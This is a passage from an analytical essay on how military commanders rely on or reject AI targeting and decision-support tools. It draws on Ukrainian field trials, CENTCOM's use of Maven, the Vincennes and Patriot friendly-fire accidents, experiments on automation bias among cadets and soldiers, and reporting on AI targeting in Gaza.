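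Ukraine has gone furthest in testing systems by using them. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average, and it now takes as little as two weeks.

This works well for small drones because they are cheap and their failures are obvious. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Ten flights are usually enough to reveal a gain that large. If ordinary drones reach the target 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, at least five out of ten will arrive in about 1% of trials with ordinary drones and 98% of trials with guided ones. At $1,000 per drone and $300 per guidance module, the ten guided flights would cost $13,000, compared with about $1 million for ten Switchblades.

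A targeting tool can do serious harm even if it rarely fails. Suppose it mistakes a fire engine for a launcher in one label out of 50. A trial of ten labels would show no such mistake about 82% of the time, and the headquarters would "simply stop using it" only after a strike had killed the crew, if it learned of the mistake at all. Steckler therefore wants testing to match the system, with quick field trials for expendable drones and years of evaluation for something like a new fighter jet. The right amount of testing for a detector would depend on whether it directs drones or nominates targets.

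The two sides disagree more about who should have the power to say no than about how to test. In December 2025, GAO recommended testing weapons in repeated short rounds, with testers involved from the start and users giving feedback throughout, which is close to what Plummer wants. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

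## Why do commanders set AI tools aside, and what does it cost?

Commanders who have no test results for an AI tool often leave it alone, and this can be the right decision. Rejecting a tool counts as algorithm aversion only if the tool was at least as good as whatever they used instead. Experimenters can check this because they know the correct answers, but in war hardly anybody records how a rejected tool would have performed. There is also little public evidence of refusals, mostly remarks by American officials and Ukrainian soldiers, and armed forces have little reason to announce that their officers won't use tools the military has bought.

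### The captain who postponed an update

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi militants, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update. A defence official who works on introducing AI told Steckler about the delay and said the captain was uncertain about using the system in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. But the official was anonymous, and the account leaves out what the software did, which tests it had passed and how long the captain waited, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the ship safer.

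It could easily have done so. Suppose the crew stops 97% of incoming missiles with the old software. The new version should raise this to 99%, but there is a 5% chance that it has a serious fault or that the crew misunderstands it, in which case they would stop only 60%. On average they would stop just over 97% with the new version, so the captain gains almost nothing by switching in the middle of a campaign. Back in port, the crew could look for faults without being under fire. If they were stopping only 90% with the old software, though, the captain ought to install the update at once. These figures are invented, but they show why the quality of the existing method matters as much as doubts about the new one.

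### What Central Command used and what it put aside

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has been more open about when it sets AI aside. In November 2023 its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that AI's performance was "still quite up and down". In a conflict, officials would more often than not "put it to the side" or use it only in very select contexts, according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). Moore was willing to use AI for simple office processes where the tool had proved mature, and for tasks where people were very likely to notice a mistake.

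Three months later, Moore gave more detail in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. In exercises in late 2023, Central Command had tried a recommendation engine, which proposed an order of attack and the best weapon for each target. Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of people. But the command had practised with Maven's image recognition for about a year, and began relying on it to look for threats in real operations after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The software helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Moore said the command did not use it to verify targets or to fire weapons.

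By November, the command was already using Maven in operations, while its technology chief was saying that officials mostly put AI aside in conflicts. Both can be true if finding possible targets was one of the "select contexts".

The refusal of the recommendation engine has the best evidence of any on record because it rests on a comparison between the tool and people doing the same job. However, Moore gave no figures and did not explain how the command decided whose proposals were better. The result is also three years old. Maven can now compare strike options itself, and the best tool in DASH-3 beat human crews, at least on problems outside their normal training. Central Command was probably right to refuse the engine in 2023, but an officer who cited that result today without repeating the comparison would be acting out of habit.

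### Ukrainian units and their pilots

Ukrainian units drop equipment more casually. One soldier told Steckler that his unit simply stops using whatever goes wrong. It could do this partly because the decision is easy to reverse. A unit that gives up on a guidance module in March can test the new version in April.

Steckler points out that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though autonomous technology was becoming easier to get. He says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. Soldiers told him that a new pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, so Ukraine's reliance on human skill takes a lot of training time.

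The number of pilots is weaker evidence that units reject AI. Drones with guidance software still need a pilot, and Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so it would need many pilots even if every unit accepted the software. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was "in use virtually everywhere", but warned that it could make mistakes.

More recent reports also show units taking up such tools. *Found It, Hit It*, Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier delighted that the AI could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot might not see it at all. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes rising demand among Ukrainian units for a German strike drone, though units may want a drone for many reasons besides its software. Ukrainians seem to be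 rejecting particular products and still relying on pilots, while using AI for the parts of the job it does well.

### The Apaches that left their drones behind

American helicopter units provide a useful parallel, although their case does not involve AI. From 2014 the US Army placed the RQ-7 Shadow, a remotely piloted reconnaissance drone, in the same units as Apache attack helicopters so that the drones could find targets for the Apaches to attack from cover.

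In Iraq in 2006, a task force had paired Apaches with other drones, and a retired colonel who commanded the brigade said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls were also poorly integrated into the cockpit, so already busy helicopter crews had to sort out a second aircraft's technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. One company commander told Steckler that they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft available.

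This refusal looks sound because the commander knew the alternative and had reason to think it better. It would have been a mistake to conclude that drones were useless to helicopters, or even that the Shadow was useless to everyone. A former operator said infantry units regarded the Shadow as a "valued asset" for watching the ground, while aviation units considered it "just a liability".

The Army was slow to learn from these refusals. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, writes that commanders had few ways to report their doubts to the Army and that it promoted people who reported success. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The programme lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A unit that quietly sets a tool aside protects itself, but the developers don't find out what to fix, and other units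 may have to discover the same faults themselves.

### Which reasons are sound?

Moore worried that people might not notice a mistake, and that is often a better reason to refuse a tool than low accuracy. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes look just like its correct answers. Another is right only 70% of the time, but officers spot nine in ten of its mistakes at a glance. Out of 100 outputs from each, officers will act on 90 correct answers and ten wrong ones from the first tool, and on 70 correct answers and three wrong ones from the second. About 96% of what they act on from the second tool is therefore right, which makes it the better choice for a strike despite its lower accuracy.

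An officer's impression that an AI tool's errors are obvious is poor evidence that they are, because people can't count the mistakes they failed to notice. Moore told Bloomberg that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is true when software labels a cloud as a school bus, but subtler errors could go unnoticed.

Officers also complain that checking a tool takes longer than doing the work themselves. Let *M* be the time a task takes by hand, *K* the time needed to check the tool's answer, and *r* the chance that the answer is usable. If it isn't, the staff has to do the task by hand after all. On average the tool saves time only if

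*K* + (1 − *r*)*M* < *M*, or *K* < *rM*.

In DASH-2, planning by hand took about 16 minutes, and 70% of the tool's recommendations were valid. At those rates, a tool saves time if the staff can check its answer in less than about 11 minutes. If checking the weather, fuel and data links takes 15 minutes, an officer is right to prefer planning by hand. The case for working by hand is much weaker for image searches, because analysts would never get to most of the images without the tool.

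A commander may find that checking an AI tool's output properly takes up the time the tool was supposed to save, which is a fair reason to refuse it for that task. Staff can make any tool look fast by skipping this check. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that American targeting with Maven now moves so quickly that people are losing the ability to verify its output.

Having a proven alternative is an equally good reason to set a tool aside, at least if someone has measured how well the alternative works. The Apache crews had better reconnaissance aircraft. Many Ukrainian units now avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, so they have less need for software that takes over when the radio link breaks. This argument becomes a defence of habit when people prefer the old method because their careers depend on it. In 2016 Major General Michael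 Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, objected to buying more drones partly because "you start taking away from manned platforms". This may have been a real concern about budgets, but it doesn't show which aircraft would do the job better. Prejudice can also favour advanced technology. Some senior Ukrainians at first resisted both small piloted drones and fibre-optic ones because they seemed too primitive, until demand from the front overcame their doubts.

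A lack of doctrine and training is a better reason to delay using an AI tool than to refuse it permanently. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, for example, sent units new drones without guidance on how to use them. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO officials have acknowledged that allies apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. Two units could therefore respond differently to the same detection. A captain under attack can't solve such problems and may reasonably wait. A commander who has had the tool in barracks for a year could have written a local rule and trained the crew, and so has less excuse for waiting.

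### Vincennes: the crew overlooked correct data

Two older air defence accidents show how much harm people can do by disregarding an automated system or by believing it too readily. Both systems followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data was accurate.

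The crew's first mistake was labelling the airliner an F-14. An operator had sent an electronic query and received a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which the airliner was not sending. The operator had set the query to the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the supposed F-14 might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

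In the last half minute before Rogers decided, a sailor reporting on the aircraft announced that it was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the altitude on a display in front of him but passed on the report without looking. He told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who gave it to him. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. When Rogers gave the order, the airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

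Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story reject information that doesn't fit it. By then he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and fighters descend when they attack. The mistake also appeared in the ship's report after the battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators later used the ship's data tapes to establish that it had been climbing.

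The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who then led Central Command, thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the correct altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered its warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide while also fighting the gunboats.

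The crew stopped consulting one part of Aegis once they had made up their minds, and they also believed a misleading reply from other equipment on the ship. Unlike the warship captain who set aside the update, they never chose to set Aegis aside. Kreps writes that Aegis "misidentified" the airliner, though she adds that operators misread the signals. Crowe was clearer that identifying the type of aircraft was up to people, since nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it. He recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could pick out the crucial information quickly.

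### Patriot: the crews trusted a false classification

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system relied too much on its computer. They shot down a British Tornado in self-defence after the software misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars. This was the first of two such losses. Commanders then tried to prevent another accident by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby. They left the system itself in automatic mode, expecting to get a second look before anything fired.

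In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the 1970s, explains how this precaution failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion told its units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at whatever the system had classified as a missile. The interceptor flew towards the false target, searched for a real one and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, the third airman to die in these accidents.

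Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system destroyed only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. That rate might reassure someone planning flights over Iraq, but an officer deciding whether to let Patriot fire should look at the 18%, because it measures how often a shot went to the wrong target.

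The crews had done roughly what the Army taught them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified targets, but training did not include this warning. Patriot's culture instead encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

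After the second accident the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. They could fire only with an Air Force controller's specific approval, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to wait for it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

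The restriction could therefore have done serious harm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had certainly succeeded against eight and probably against the ninth. None caused damage. Commanders had relied on the system too much, and when this killed their own pilots, they had to give up a defence that had been working very well against missiles.

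A narrower rule might have kept more of the benefit, but it would have had to depend on something other than the software's label, such as whether friendly aircraft were nearby or another radar had detected a launch. An order to fire automatically "only at missiles" would not have saved either aircraft, because the software had reported a missile both times. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, more control by operators, and repairs to the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed very badly.

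### Who gets the blame?

Officers may also refuse a new tool because they expect to take the blame if they depart from custom and something goes wrong. These two accidents give that fear little support. General Crist issued a letter of censure to the Vincennes officer who had passed on the altitude report without checking it, but Crowe objected and the defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody in the crew faced disciplinary action. After the F/A-18 accident, an Army board, if anything, wanted to punish an officer for following custom. It recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had followed their training.

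Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, expects AI to shift blame in the opposite direction. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed an AI recommendation can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Hay gives no example of a commander who escaped punishment this way, so his claim is more a plausible prediction than a finding.

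Both arguments could be right in different headquarters. Refusing AI is the cautious career move where hardly anyone uses it, but the unusual choice where the Pentagon has given everybody a Maven account. In both, fear of blame pushes officers towards what their colleagues do, regardless of whether the tool works. Fear of blame is the only reason on the list that is purely self-protective. A commander should, however, worry about being unable to explain to an investigator why an output seemed believable, because that usually means the evidence for it was weak.

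### Refusing a tool in most settings

A commander can reasonably refuse a tool in most situations and still use it in a few. The Army originally intended to treat Patriot's automatic mode this way. According to Hawley, the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit and missing a warhead would have been far worse than wasting an interceptor. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in much more crowded skies. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step, and the apparent success made the Army complacent.

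Base rates help explain why an automatic mode can suit one battle and not another. Suppose the software correctly recognises every missile but also reports one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. During a mass attack with 50 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it would produce an average of 0.1 false reports, so about 99.8% of its missile reports would be correct. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, as in Iraq, it would produce about four false reports, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be friendly aircraft. A commander could sensibly leave the automatic mode off during the campaign but switch it on for an hour if a mass attack began, preferably after clearing friendly aircraft from the area.

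Central Command divided up its AI tools in a similar way. Image recognition suited its search for rocket launchers because there were what Moore called "an awful lot" of them, more than people could easily find alone, and a person looked at whatever the software found. Staff could already choose weapons well without help, so a tool that did it worse had little to offer them. An officer could accept the first tool and refuse the second without being inconsistent.

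People who rarely use a tool forget how it behaves. Hawley suspects that the tactical director in Iraq either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A crew that keeps an automatic mode for emergencies needs to practise with it regularly, including seeing what happens when someone orders the launchers to ready.

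## Do officers trust AI advice too much or too little?

In experiments, cadets and soldiers have mostly been at least as cautious with AI advice as with human advice. Accounts from the war in Gaza describe much less caution, with intelligence staff approving targets in seconds. Both may be accurate, because the experiments did not reproduce the quotas, orders and long shifts of a wartime headquarters. The experiments are also weaker evidence of distrust than some of their published percentages suggest.

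### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten more, some with features partly or wholly hidden.

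After most answers, the cadets received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether to describe the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether to call it extensively tested or still undergoing tests, and whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education.

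The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the third row include trials in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. The researchers gave wrong advice in about half the trials, and counting only those trials roughly doubles the percentages. The last row comes from a statistical model (a regression) that used only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. This row is more useful to a commander, who needs to know how often people will follow a tool when it is wrong.

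### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and made no change therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

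The numbers support this reading. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they supposedly rejected it in 229 of about 258. For all of those to be real refusals, the cadets would have had to get at least 89% of these pictures wrong at first. In practice they had got 77% right. At that rate, the AI could have corrected them in only about 59 trials, so even if they had refused every time, refusals would have made up 11% of all trials instead of 44%.

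The study acknowledges part of this problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. The 45% is therefore poor evidence that officers distrust AI. It also can't show that cadets and the public are equally averse to AI, because the two groups probably had different numbers of mistakes for the AI to correct.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did is better supported, but it may reflect skill more than their view of AI. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

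The surveys were also three years apart, with the public tested in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that this hardly matters because recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about the task, but it is less convincing about people's caution, because by 2025 the cadets had had more chance to see AI tools make confident mistakes, regardless of what West Point had taught them. They were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers and to doubt that it is more accurate than people.

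### A tested adviser

The cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. They switched answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. They responded more to testing, switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive tests and 4.6% when it was still undergoing them. The public's rates were almost the same in both testing conditions. A table in the study gives higher overall switching rates, so the ratio between the two conditions is a safer guide than the exact levels.

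This is encouraging, because a tool's test record is a much better basis for relying on it than whether it is a machine. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a description, as an officer does when a supplier says a product has passed its trials. Trusting such descriptions would help them only if somebody had run relevant tests.

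Both advisers were right only about half the time, no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Anyone who knew this would have ignored them, but the cadets could not have known, since they received no feedback after practice. Because neither adviser was accurate, the experiment could not show whether the cadets would learn to rely on a good tool.

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

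If officers follow the same curve, a one-hour introduction to AI might make some of them worse at using it. This is uncertain because the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. Also, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI had no significant effect of its own.

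### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel came much closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface of a decision support system used in combat, then ran the experiments. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

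*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The researchers found no automation bias, although the project's description had asked whether soldiers might defer to AI because it seemed objective. The abstract and Shereshevsky's account give the direction of the effect but not its size. A gap of two percentage points would matter little to a headquarters, but a gap of 20 would mean that staff were rejecting many targets nominated by AI that they would have accepted from a colleague.

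The gap between officers' reliance on people and on software can grow with expected collateral damage even if officers aren't prejudiced against machines. Suppose an officer expects human identifications to be right 95% of the time and the software's to be right 90% of the time. When little collateral damage is likely, the officer requires 80% accuracy and approves both. If there are families nearby and the officer requires 93%, only the human identification is approved, though the officer's opinion of the software hasn't changed. The soldiers' preference for a human source counts as algorithm aversion only if the software was at least as accurate as the analysts.

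### Do explanations help?

The soldiers' preference for human sources shrank when they saw more detail about the evidence. In the second experiment, each proposed strike came with three pieces of source data, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion, but Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

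A soldier who sees only a recommendation has to judge it by its source. If the soldier can also see that a drone filmed a launcher in a yard and a second sensor detected it, they can judge the evidence itself, and it matters less who or what compiled that evidence.

But explanations can close the gap without improving decisions. Suppose soldiers approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 55 of 100 proposed by software, and explanations raise the second figure to 70. The explanations have helped a great deal if the 15 extra strikes are all on real launchers, but if five are on fire engines, they have mainly made the software more persuasive. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which is a good sign, but soldiers can think harder about a recommendation and still not notice that it is wrong.

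*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review of research outside the military, by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Measures that made people think critically and verify the output independently worked better. A picture the analyst can examine is therefore probably more useful than a sentence explaining the software's output.

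### What senior officers say they would trust

Experiments on senior officers are rare, and the main American one measured opinions rather than decisions. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services will choose many of their future generals and admirals from this group. In this conjoint experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), each officer rated nine versions of an imaginary new AI-enabled technology used by the Army in a large war. The technology's features varied at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one.

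On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 59 when the technology had moderate precision and 70 when it had the highest. It was 68 when people and the machine shared control and 59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and liked it least for fully autonomous strikes. International regulation raised trust by about nine points compared with no regulation. Whether China or an ally also used the technology made no clear difference.

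Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. The highest casualty figure in the survey lowered trust by 31 points compared with the lowest, almost three times the effect of raising precision from moderate to the highest level. Software can identify every launcher correctly and still be part of a campaign that kills hundreds of civilians, so this result suggests that many officers were rating whether they approved of using the technology as well as whether it would work.

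The ratings fit the idea that officers want more accuracy when mistakes have worse consequences. One officer wrote that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, precision should be above 95%. But it is easy to set a high standard in a questionnaire. None of the officers had a queue of targets to clear, and as Lushenko notes, the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario described a technology used by troops in battle.

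### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

An Australian study suggests that people may pay little attention to AI when they think they can see for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 54 officer cadets play a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a label like those image recognition software produces, which could be right or wrong.

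The labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tried again with 27 other cadets. They still found no significant effect.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect from the labels. The second round produced only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the margin of error on the difference between right and wrong labels was roughly 12 percentage points either way, compared with about eight in the first round. A label that prevented one mistake in 15 would be valuable to a real checkpoint team, but this experiment could easily have missed it.

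The cadets needed help. According to the study's statistical model, the chance of a correct decision in the clear clips was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera. About two-thirds of cadets would therefore have shot someone holding the camera. The researchers describe the group as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

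Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. However, about half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, so the cadets were right to stop trusting them. Losing trust after one mistake would have been a harmful overreaction if the labels had been right 95% of the time. The researchers recommend setting the AI's accuracy at 80% in future experiments, which would test whether people give up on a tool worth using.

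### Why people might approve targets faster in war

Reports from Gaza give a very different picture. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Guardian of spending about 20 seconds on each target, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and analysts' fatigue probably all contributed to such short checks.

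The Israeli military rejects this account. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had made the human-led process more accurate, and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* also says the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, citing later reporting by the Post. It attributes how the Israeli military used the software to the confidence levels its commanders would accept.

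That explanation would remove much of the conflict with the experiments, in which each participant decided how much evidence was enough. In a headquarters, someone else may have made that decision weeks earlier. If a commander orders staff to accept any identification with a confidence score above 80%, for example, an analyst who doubts the software may still approve the target because the order leaves little room to refuse.

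Quotas can have a similar effect without any rule about the software. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts an exchange first published by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded to know why it had not struck 5,000. The account shows pressure on the head of the army, but not how much of it reached the analysts. If it did reach them, an analyst who rejected a name would have had to explain a shortfall, whereas the West Point cadets lost nothing by keeping their own answer.

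#### When a person has no way to check

Time pressure alone does not explain the difference. The cadets had at most ten seconds to classify each aircraft, half the time the Israeli officer described, and they still rarely followed wrong advice. Their check was simple because the wing shape was on the screen. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a "launcher" is a fire engine, but it is far too short to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group when the evidence is a pattern that software found in his phone calls.

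Some rounds of the West Point study resemble this second case because the picture completely hid one of the aircraft's three identifying features. The researchers left these rounds out of their main comparison because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. The low rates of automation bias therefore come from people who could check the advice for themselves, and may not apply to an analyst who cannot.

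The study also could not measure how much people rely on software when it raises no alert, because participants always received a picture and had to answer.

#### The tenth picture and the five-hundredth

Repetition may matter even more. The West Point test took about 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A tool worth fielding should be right much more often. If it is right 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that the first ten outputs a user sees are all correct, and the user may start to see checking as wasted effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

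A better tool can make its users more careless. Suppose an analyst reviews 500 labels in a week. A tool that is right 80% of the time makes 100 mistakes, and an alert analyst catches 90 of them. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes only 25, but an analyst who has stopped looking closely might catch just five. The analyst then passes on 20 mistakes instead of ten, although the tool makes a quarter as many. These catch rates are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. An experiment with ten pictures is unlikely to detect this effect.

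Grief and anger are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. One Israeli officer interviewed by the Guardian trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, and said that everyone there had lost people in the 7 October attack. The officer may have been right that a grieving soldier would choose targets badly, but grief can also affect the person who checks the software's choices. In the replica experiments, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to the reader's summary on Schneier on Security. Another reader there wondered whether people had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Soldiers may well take more care when they expect someone to examine their answers than they would at the end of a long shift.

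#### Few approvals per target, many targets

Even if officers in war are as sceptical as those in the experiments, a force can still rely heavily on AI because the software proposes so many targets. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias in the replica experiments, considers the scale and speed of target production the more serious danger. For example, a traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day.

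At that rate the software would propose about 18,000 targets a year. Suppose reviewers approve half of them, but 90% of the targets proposed by analysts. They are harder on the software, yet they approve about 9,000 of its targets and only 90 of the analysts'. Suppose also that, because of this caution, only 2% of the approved AI targets are wrong, compared with 5% of the human ones. The force would still carry out about 180 mistaken strikes a year on the software's advice, and four or five on the analysts'.

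## How far did commanders rely on AI targeting in Gaza and Iran?

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Israeli commanders let their staff act on an AI-generated list of suspected militants with almost no checking, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denies this. American commanders used AI throughout their 2026 air campaign against Iran, but outsiders don't know how carefully people checked the software's proposals, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the campaign's worst known mistake. Both militaries have announced how many targets they struck, but almost everything known about how people reviewed those targets comes from unnamed officials.

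### Gospel and Lavender

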